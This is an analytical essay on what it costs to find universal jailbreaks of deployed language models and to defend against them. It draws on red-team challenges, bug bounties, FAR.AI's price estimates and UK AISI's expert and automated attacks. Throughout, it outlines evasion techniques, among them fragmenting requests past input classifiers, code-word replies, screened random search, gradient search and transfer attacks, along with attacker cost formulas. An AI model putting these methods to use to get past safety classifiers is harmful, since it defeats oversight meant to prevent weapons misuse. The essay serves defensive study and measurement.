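# What it costs to find universal jailbreaks and to defend deployed language models against them

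## Universal jailbreaks and the costs on each side

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that run them forbid some uses, such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and with serious cyberattacks, and add safeguards to enforce those rules. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that the model answers it despite the safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak can be reused to get a model to answer most of the forbidden requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Universal jailbreaks are much rarer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge the company ran on an early set of defences, in which 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons and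 four of them went on to do so on all eight.

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak has to search for it only once and can then reuse, publish or sell it. The developer has to run its defence on every exchange, nearly all of them innocent, and loses some goodwill each time the defence blocks a legitimate request by mistake. Whether this gives the attacker an advantage, and whether that advantage will grow as models improve and computing gets cheaper, depends on how large each side's costs are and on how "advantage" is defined.

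### How developers protect a deployed model

One layer of defense inside the model is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining forbidden requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but the attacker talks directly to the model that has to refuse, and can argue with it, disguise the request or bury the request in other material.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models or components that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. An input classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, and either can stop the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past each kind. Some scattered a request in fragments through harmless text, which got it past the input classifier. Others had the model reply in innocent-sounding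 code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. Anthropic's later systems judge the request and answer together.

Anthropic also monitors past conversations offline, where it can use more powerful classifiers than on live traffic because no user is waiting. It can ban users when it finds misuse. The company closed accounts and strengthened its safeguards after finding researchers whose biological work with its models could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. It also exempts some vetted customers from its live classifiers, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, though an attack that exposes a flaw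 in the whole design may take weeks or months to fix.

The comparison of attack and defense costs applies mostly to hosted models, because almost none of these defenses are available for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained-in refusals, that whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine.

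### What counts as universal

Testers roughly agree on what a universal jailbreak is but disagree on the standard a jailbreak must meet to count as one. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, uses a success rate. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. The final round of testing used 72 requests per domain.

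Anthropic's strictest standard involves fewer questions but closer scrutiny of the answers. A red-teamer (someone with permission to attack the system in order to test it) has to get answers to all eight target questions, and each answer has to contain at least half as many of the relevant technical details as an unguarded model would give. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, requires a single prompt that clears all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system. Under FAR.AI's definition, an attack that triggers moderation still counts if it gets the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses the looser wording "a range of malicious requests" and reports that it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

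The apparent effort needed to find a universal jailbreak depends on how success is defined. Cunningham and colleagues used two standards: clearing more than five of the eight questions, and clearing all eight. Against an older defence, red-teamers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 attacks that met the looser standard and four that met the stricter one, or about one per 53,000 queries and one per 174,000. Against a later two-stage system, 569,000 queries produced five attacks that met the looser standard and none that met the stricter one, so the stricter standard gives only a lower bound on the number of queries needed. However, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

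OpenAI made a similar distinction in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered $25,000 for one prompt that cleared all ten of its questions and $10,000 for clearing them with several prompts.

An attacker must also test a jailbreak before relying on it, and the amount of testing depends on the success rate that the definition of "universal" requires. Timm and colleagues use a standard sample-size formula, which gives 103 test requests for a threshold of 75%. The same formula gives 142 for a threshold of 60% and 60 for one of 85%, because success rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample. In their model, this reduction in testing is enough to make the estimated price of a jailbreak fall as the threshold rises, the reverse of what Anthropic's counts would suggest. Presumably that happens only where strong jailbreaks are plentiful, so that a higher threshold excludes few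 of them. Where they are scarce, the difficulty of finding one outweighs the reduction in testing. In both cases, the price of a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### A simple account of costs

Let S be the search cost, everything an attacker spends before holding one confirmed universal jailbreak. Let u be the cost of each use, and N the number of uses, by the finder or by anyone the finder shares it with. Then

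attacker's total cost = S + uN, and the cost per use = S/N + u.

Each use's share of the search effort shrinks towards zero as N grows, which is what makes a universal jailbreak attractive. But each use can still take substantial work. In Anthropic's public challenge, people who had already answered seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours of active work to get the last one. Their strategy carried over, but they had to adapt it to each new question.

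For the defender, let F be the fixed cost of building and testing the safeguards, and Q the number of exchanges the model handles. Each exchange carries an overhead c, the extra computing that the safeguards use. A fraction f of exchanges are false positives, legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts, and each of these loses the developer an amount L. Finally, P is spending on patches, and H is the expected harm from attacks that get through. Then

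defender's total cost = F + Q(c + fL) + P + H.

The figures in this table are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value for one year |
|---|---|---|
| S | search cost | $10,000 |
| u | cost per use | $5 |
| N | number of uses | 1,000 |
| F | building and testing safeguards | $3 million |
| Q | exchanges | 10 billion |
| c | overhead per exchange | $0.0001, or 1% of a running cost of one cent |
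| f | false positives | 0.05% of exchanges |
| L | loss per false positive | $0.20 |
| P | patches | $500,000 |

The attacker spends $15,000, or $15 per use. Someone who needed the jailbreak only once and had to find it alone would pay $10,005. The defender spends $3 million on construction, $1 million on overhead, $1 million on false positives and $500,000 on patches, for a total of $5.5 million before counting H.

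Small changes to the terms that Q multiplies have a large effect on the total cost. Raising the overhead from 1% to 25% increases that item from $1 million to $25 million, and raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5% increases the loss from $1 million to $10 million. The fixed cost per exchange, by contrast, falls as volume grows. A fixed cost of $3 million comes to 0.03 cents per exchange over 10 billion exchanges, but a company with 10 million exchanges would pay 30 cents for each, 30 times the cost of producing the answer.

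The table omits a value for H because nobody has a good estimate. Anthropic considers it infeasible at present to confidently quantify the risk of catastrophic harm by this route. A developer also cannot set the terms independently. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of its cybersecurity classifiers, the band of probably harmless requests that they block to be sure of catching the harmful ones. Widening this margin lowers H but raises f.

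The same account helps explain why some jailbreaks worry developers more than others. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which has four components. The first is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which is roughly the value of a use. The second is breadth, the number of different tasks the technique works on, and greater breadth raises N. The third, "ease of weaponization", corresponds to a low u. The fourth, discoverability, reflects the search cost facing the next attacker. A technique that is already public gets the full score because S is close to zero for everyone else.

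### One hole against many hurdles

An old argument in computer security holds that a defender has to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic similarly describes the security of its own systems as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". The argument also applies to jailbreaks. FAR.AI counted over 10^8 ways of combining the 67 published or home-made techniques in its collection, and no developer can test them all. Attackers may also find a hole outside the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a large body of traffic bypassed the classifiers over eleven months.

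But the argument assumes that an attacker can keep using a jailbreak once they find it. If the developer notices and patches each jailbreak after R uses, the attacker has to search again each time, and the cost per use becomes S/R + u. In the example above, if the developer patches after every 100 uses, the attacker needs ten searches for 1,000 uses, and the cost per use rises from $15 to $105.

Detection can reverse the old argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once, because an attacker who needs many queries must escape notice on all of them, while the defender needs to catch only one. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If each query had an independent 5% chance of exposing the account (again an assumed figure), an attacker who sent 50 queries would escape notice about 8% of the time.

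Layered defences add to this, provided that the layers fail on different attacks. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they miss the same ones. Real layers fall in between. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers of different sizes tended to rank attacks similarly. A text classifier and a linear probe agreed less, and combining those two stopped more attacks. A linear probe is a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations and takes very little compute to run.

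The strength of this reply depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer gives the monitors few chances to catch them and may finish before any patch arrives. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that need only a little guidance. The second search may also cost less than the first. Timm and colleagues expect developers to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they rebuilt published methods with new wording, believing that the underlying mechanism would still work. If they are right, an attacker must pay for another search after a patch, but it may cost only a fraction of S.

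### Three meanings of "favours the attacker"

In the worked example, the defender spends $5.5 million and the attacker $15,000, a ratio of more than 350 to one. The ratio is probably similar for every large developer, and people who say that costs favour the attacker may be comparing these totals. The comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because the defender's money protects 10 billion exchanges against all attackers at once. Including the fixed cost, the defence costs about a twentieth of a cent per exchange, or about 5.5% of the cost of running the model.

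A different comparison is between how much further spending by the defender raises the attacker's costs and how much further spending by the attacker achieves. Suppose that $100,000 of extra classifier work doubles S from $10,000 to $20,000. Against one attacker, the defender has spent $100,000 to add $10,000 to the attacker's costs. If fifty groups each have to search for themselves, the same work adds $500,000 to their combined costs, but if they share one jailbreak it adds only $10,000. Comparing further spending can therefore favour a different side than comparing total spending. Better engineering can also improve a defence while reducing its running costs. The last system that Cunningham and colleagues tested used 3.5% of the computing of the older one, and red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in it at about a quarter of the rate per query.

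Whether an attack happens depends more on a third question, which is whether it is worth the price to the attacker. If each use is worth V to the attacker, the attack is worthwhile when V exceeds S/N + u, plus some allowance for the risk of getting caught. On the assumed figures, a criminal planning a thousand uses worth $20 each would go ahead, while a person with one question worth $1,000 would not start searching, though either would use a jailbreak from a public forum. Someone planning mass murder is limited by money, skill and time rather than by expected revenue. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack.

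The attacker also compares the price of breaking a model with the cost of getting the same help elsewhere. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, so even if one developer makes its model too expensive to attack, the attacker may still be able to get that help cheaply from another.

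## The dollar cost of searching for a universal jailbreak

The $10,000 search cost in the worked example above was an assumption. In July 2026, FAR.AI published estimates by Timm and colleagues of this cost for four leading models. They found universal jailbreaks for two of the models, and estimated that finding one cost between $102 and $581. They found none for the other two, and estimated that a search by their method would cost more than $14,200. These figures depend heavily on what counts as part of the search.

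The estimates come from a large automated test of Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI). Timm and colleagues built candidate attacks from their collection of 67 techniques. Each attack used one core technique to carry the harmful request, usually with additions such as a persona for the model or an encoding that obscured the text. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified 500 more by hand. All the attacks were static, so even the follow-up messages had fixed wording that didn't depend on the model's replies.

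The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the 72 requests in each domain asked for specific technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful. Running every candidate on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million exchanges, so the testers began with eight requests per domain and kept the candidates that succeeded on at least four. They tried those on 24 new requests, then ran the ones that succeeded on at least half of these on the full set of 72. A candidate that reached 75% on the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Even so, the opening round took 240,000 exchanges.

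### From test results to a price

One jailbreak can be enough for an attacker, so Timm and colleagues estimated the expected cost of finding one that works against one model in one domain. Their hypothetical attacker takes candidates from the pool in random order and screens each on eight requests. If a candidate succeeds on at least four, the attacker runs it on about 95 more to confirm that it works on 75% of requests. The search stops at the first candidate that passes this second test.

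With the letters changed to avoid a clash with those used earlier, the estimated search cost is

S = a × [k + p(K − k)] × (J / W) × D.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| a | average price of one attempt, from the tokens used and the developer's price per token | $0.02 (assumed) |
| k | requests in the screen | 8 |
| K | requests in the screen and confirmation together | 103 |
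| p | average chance that a candidate passes the screen | 5% (assumed) |
| J | number of candidates in the pool | 1,000 (assumed) |
| W | total success weight, roughly the number of candidates that would pass both tests | 20 (assumed) |
| D | redundancy factor, a correction for near-duplicates | 2 (assumed) |

The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate takes eight attempts, and the 5% that pass the screen take another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75. With a total success weight of 20 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker expects to try 50 candidates to find one that succeeds, and the redundancy factor doubles that to 100. The search therefore takes 1,275 attempts and costs about $25.50.

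Nearly all the saving comes from the screen. Without it, the attacker would make 103 attempts on every candidate, and the same search would cost about $206. The screen also discards few good candidates, since one that works on 80% of requests will pass about 99% of the time. One that works on only 10% will pass about 0.5% of the time.

The figure of 103 depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. Let t be the success rate that counts as universal, and let m be the margin by which a good jailbreak should exceed it. If the attacker accepts a 5% chance of passing a jailbreak that only just reaches t, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that reaches t + m, then

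K = [(1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.842 × √((t + m)(1 − t − m))) / m]², rounded up.

With t = 0.75 and m = 0.10, this gives 103. Halving the margin to five percentage points raises the number to 441, and doubling it to 20 points lowers it to 21. The cost is roughly proportional to this number, so anyone who needs only a rough estimate of a jailbreak's reliability will pay much less than the published price.

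To get W, Timm and colleagues multiply each candidate's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing confirmation, then add up the products. They calculate the chance of passing confirmation from an adjusted success rate, which counts a measured rate of 50% or less as zero and a rate above 90% as fully reliable, with a sliding scale in between. This adjustment acts almost like a sharp cut-off, since a candidate with a measured rate of 70% has about a 1% chance of passing confirmation and one with a rate of 80% has about a 97% chance.

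The redundancy factor is harder to justify. For each pair of candidates, Timm and colleagues measure overlap as the number of techniques the two have in common, divided by the number that appear in either, after leaving out techniques that every candidate shares. If n candidates are equally successful, then

D = 1 + (n − 1) × average overlap.

Twenty successful candidates with an average overlap of just over 5% give a D of 2. D is meant to reflect that ten variations on one idea expose a single weakness in the model, not the ten that unrelated jailbreaks would expose. This matters to a developer, who may be able to fix the single weakness with one patch. But an attacker who draws at random from this pool does as well with twenty near-duplicates as with twenty unrelated jailbreaks, since one candidate in 50 works either way. The expected cost in the example would be half as large for that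 attacker. D makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with other collections of techniques, who may lack the one idea that works.

### Prices by model and domain

The table gives the estimates for the two models that failed the test, with and without the cheap screen.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
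| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is over $14,200 in all five domains, because none of the 1,500 candidates was universal in any domain. The same was true of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

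Screening makes the search about five to eleven times cheaper, so an attacker's method matters more here than the choice of domain, which changes the price by a factor of about two. The price also depends on the number of requests in the screen. Using three instead of eight lowers the median price across domains from $164 to $122 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $285 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using 30 raises it to $323 and $979, respectively, because the attacker spends too much on candidates that won't work. The order of the models stayed the same at every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so I would trust that ranking much more than any single dollar figure.

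Timm and colleagues also report a simpler figure, the total spent on random search against a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That average is $58 for Grok 4.5, from 63 jailbreaks, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 18, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. The averages are lower than the prices in the table probably because they count near-duplicates in full, while the redundancy factor discounts them. The difference is clearest in cyber, which is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive in the table of the four where a jailbreak was found. That reversal would make sense if most of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas. The $24 can be lower than the overall $58 because the overall figure includes spending in all five domains but counts each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several.

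A jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count toward the $58 average for Grok 4.5, and none was universal in biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless presents $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. It also contrasts the $58 with $14,000 for the strongest models, although the first figure is an average and the second is a lower bound from a different calculation. By the table's figures, the strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

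### What the $14,200 lower bound means

When no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite price. To get a finite number, Timm and colleagues use the "rule of three", a standard way of bounding a success rate after a run of failures. If three in every thousand candidates were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. So after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below three in a thousand. Setting W to three gives the lowest price consistent with the failures at that level of confidence.

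This is a lower bound on what attackers would spend on average, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly three in a thousand candidates worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average but would have about a 9% chance of succeeding within the first 33. The bound also doesn't show which of the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is hardest to break. It is $14,200 for all of them, with or without the screen, even though their prices per token differ, so it looks like one common limit.

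More importantly, the rule applies only to further random draws from the same pool. Three in a thousand is a limit on the share of FAR.AI's static combinations that work, and it doesn't apply to attacks outside that collection. The pool contains no adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost, while acknowledging that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, but it means that $14,200 can't be used to estimate what a different kind of search would cost.

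### Expertise, grading errors and tools

Choosing the combinations by hand worked far better than random search. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random search. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any model or domain and had to spread them evenly over the 23 core techniques, so someone with a particular target could presumably do better.

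The red-teamer concentrated on a small set of techniques that each raised the success rate, while random search also drew many that did little or even lowered it. The model and domain combinations weakest against random search were also weakest against the hand-picked attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini. Expertise seems to have helped the red-teamer exploit the same weaknesses faster, at least among static attacks. But all 500 hand-picked attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The published prices are for random search, so they overstate what an expert who already knows what tends to work would spend, if the expert's time is free.

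Grading errors also raise the prices. Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer had to satisfy all three. When Timm and colleagues checked 600 results by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

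In biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on that assumption and fail. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same process found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is still weaker evidence of strong protection than it looks. A separate result also suggests strong protection in biology. When the testers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, the providers' systems blocked more than 80% of them before Grok 4.5 could answer, and nearly all of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini, they blocked less than 3% of the requests in the other four domains.

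Timm and colleagues argue that the grading errors do not affect comparisons between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, since the graders missed similar shares of successes, 23.0% for Grok 4.3 and 24.7% for Gemini. The hand-checked sample can't provide a miss rate for the Claude or GPT models because it contained no successful attacks on either. The graders also did not check whether the answers were accurate, which a real attacker would have to do and a novice might be unable to do.

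The price excludes the cost of tools, as if the attacker already had FAR.AI's software for combining techniques, running the attacks and grading the answers. FAR.AI therefore cautions in the launch announcement that the figures indicate the difficulty of the search and are not market prices. If building such a toolkit took an engineer three months at $15,000 a month (both figures are assumed), it would cost $45,000, more than 400 times the $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Spread over 100 searches, that would add $450 to each, still more than any of the Grok prices with a screen. An attacker with simpler tools would pay less for them and probably more for each search. FAR.AI notes that the building blocks of some of its jailbreaks were easy to find on public forums, so collecting the techniques may cost relatively little.

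The formula also leaves out the cost of getting caught. The search in the worked example takes 1,275 attempts, nearly all of them openly dangerous requests. If each had the 5% chance of exposing the account assumed earlier, the attacker would lose about 64 accounts. Replacing them might easily cost more than the $25.50 of computing. This kind of search could therefore cost many times the published price against a provider that monitors and bans effectively. The published price may be about right for an attacker who already has the tools and targets a provider without effective monitoring and bans.

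### Later models

In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still named only the four models from July, although OpenAI and Google had released newer ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, covers some of the newer models, but it reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, not a dollar cost. That chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons with Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need an average of about 18 attempts to break Neon's safeguards and about 71 to break Astra's. These figures can't be soundly converted into FAR.AI's prices, because a single break is far less than a universal jailbreak.

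### Counting operations instead of dollars

If a developer halves its price per token, the estimated dollar cost of breaking its model also halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the attacker's arithmetic operations instead. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens, so an eight-billion-parameter model processing 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion. The count includes operations by the target model, any second model that writes the attacks, and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. It also includes the extra operations needed when an attack calculates how small changes to the prompt would affect the target's answer.

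A curve for each model and attack plots the share of requests broken against the average number of operations spent. The main summary measure is the compute needed to break half of the requests. Another measure, average efficiency, is meant to capture the risk gained per operation. Its printed definition divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of compute, which would give an average success rate. The results are in risk per trillion operations, so the calculation presumably divides by compute again.

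Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on small open-weight models, with at most ten queries for each request. The cheapest disguises the request in one of eight preset ways, chosen at random. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after seeing the target's reply. The most expensive, gradient search, uses the target's own parameters to look for a string of text that makes the target more likely to comply. The table shows the compute needed to get a model to comply with half of the 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

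| Model | Stock disguises (trillion operations) | Rewriting (trillion operations) | Gradient search (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferred answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on checkable tasks | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
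| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The four versions of Tulu 3 come from successive stages in the training of one model. The model was hardest to break after the first of three training stages, and the later stages undid part of that protection. After the last stage, stock disguises needed about half as much compute as after the first, and they succeeded on 90% of requests within ten queries, up from 50%. A developer that measured robustness midway through training would therefore overestimate how well the finished model resisted attack.

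Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B made attacks that rewrite the request over 40% more expensive and those that use stock disguises about 15% more expensive. But it also raised the success rate of gradient search after ten queries from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, while gradient search produces strings that look nothing like it. For the safety-trained model, the cost also varied by a factor of about five between kinds of harm, with harassment the most expensive and cybercrime the cheapest.

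An attacker can also run the expensive search on a small model and send only the result to the real target. Text found by gradient search on a model with half a billion parameters jailbroke an eight-billion-parameter model on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so further computing on the small model didn't help. This looks like a poor way to find a universal jailbreak, but it costs little and the target's developer sees almost none of the search.

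These results are closer to measuring the price of a single answer than the search cost S, because the attacks start again on each request and nobody has to confirm that one method works across a whole domain. The absolute costs are also tiny. Gradient search took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request, and the other two attacks cost half a cent at most. Even a twentyfold increase in compute may therefore deter nobody, since it would raise the cost to at most $1 per request.

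Counting operations allows fair comparisons between attacks regardless of hardware or prices. It works less well for hosted models, which matter most here, because their developers usually don't publish parameter counts and an attacker pays the listed price whatever the underlying computing costs. It also leaves out delays and memory limits, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge. Dollar estimates reflect what an attacker would pay the provider, but they change with every price cut. Neither method includes the attack designer's working hours, which may well cost more than the computing when the target is one of the best-defended models.

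## Expert time and automated search

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured some of the labour that FAR.AI's prices leave out, by timing its own experts. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

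The two times measure different kinds of work. For the first system, the experts applied a public attack they already knew, which someone else had invented. For the second, they had to develop a new one, presumably because no public attack worked. A system's time will stay at a few minutes as long as one public attack still works on it, and will rise to hours once the developer has blocked them all. It would drop back to minutes if the new attack leaked before the developer blocked it.

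Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He credits the improvement to targeted investment by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. But the institute compared only two systems, and the choice of systems may explain much of the fortyfold difference. Among the latest models from different developers, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference. On a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours and those for other kinds of harm about 10 minutes.

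Luck also affects these figures if each comes from a single search. If we assume that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a search that takes seven hours on average would end within 45 minutes one time in ten and last more than 16 hours one time in ten.

Time is also measured only until the system complies. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

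### Tests of newer models

The 2026 figures come mostly from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 (2026) reports that a universal jailbreak in cybersecurity took six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many turns. If this is comparable with the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology, the time needed to break cyber safeguards rose a lot in a few months, at least at OpenAI. The six hours apply to a system that the public never used, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

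For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system card (2026) says only that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Unlike outside attackers, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would presumably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

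The next model, GPT-6 Astra, has a published refusal rate but no published figure for expert time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone drawing attacks at random from that set would need almost five times as many attempts per success against Astra as against Sol. An expert would drop the attacks that fail and work on the ones that come close, so expert hours could increase by much less. In UK AISI's list of Red Team posts up to 23 November 2026, no title mentions new expert-hour figures.

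### Turning hours into money

The table converts the published times into costs at three assumed hourly rates, roughly those of a junior engineer, an experienced security consultant and a scarce specialist.

| Test | Expert time | At $50 an hour | At $150 an hour | At $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | $8 | $25 | $83 |
| Weaker developer's model, biological misuse | 30 minutes | $25 | $75 | $250 |
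| Stronger developer's model, biological misuse | 5 hours | $250 | $750 | $2,500 |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | $300 | $900 | $3,000 |
| Later system, biological misuse | over 7 hours | over $350 | over $1,050 | over $3,500 |

These sums are small, even for the best-defended systems. But they cover only the hours an expert spends on the attack, and the institute's team had already spent two years building tools and learning what worked. If we also assume that a capable programmer would need 1,000 hours of practice to reach that level, the training would cost $50,000 at the lowest rate. The table's figures depend on experts doing this work for criminals at an ordinary wage, but many would refuse, and the rest would probably want extra pay for the legal risk.

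All of this effort goes into finding a jailbreak. Reusing a finished one can take far less skill. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique that takes specialists months to find can still score high for ease of weaponization. At $150 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $1,050, or about a dollar per use if the jailbreak is used 1,000 times.

Reusing a jailbreak is especially valuable in cybersecurity, where OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. If an attacker had to spend 10 minutes rewording the request at each of 100 turns (assumed figures), one task would take nearly 17 hours. A jailbreak that works throughout the task would avoid almost all of that work, which is why OpenAI focuses on blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on only one task. Jailbreaking skills can also be taught. According to AI Frontiers,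 the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks.

### The bill for an automated search

Software can replace much of the expert's trial and error. The institute's red team already combines expert work with automation. When an unnamed system refused a dangerous request, the team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

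In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated adaptive attack found universal jailbreaks against two deployed defenses. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against GPT-5's input classifier, or at most 0.05 cents per query. Seven hours of expert time at $50 an hour would cost more than either attack.

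Developing the attack took UK AISI months and cost far more than running it. If two researchers worked on it for four months at $15,000 a month each (assumed figures), their pay came to $120,000, more than 360 times the larger bill. Reproducing the attack is cheaper but still takes skill, since a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to do it even with the institute's help. At the same assumed salary, four weeks would cost roughly $15,000. The institute withheld some of the details and released neither the code nor the attack text, so an outsider would start with less information.

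As with FAR.AI's software, the cost per jailbreak falls as the attacker reuses the tool. The tool costs $15,000 and each run costs $330, so a single jailbreak costs $15,330, ten cost $1,830 each and a hundred cost $480 each. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have developed defences against this attack, so the tool may not stay useful long enough to produce a hundred jailbreaks.

Failed runs would raise the cost of each success, from $330 to $1,650 if we assume that only one run in five succeeds. The automated attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the institute used a separate jailbreak found by a person, which it describes as much easier to develop.

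### Queries leave a trail

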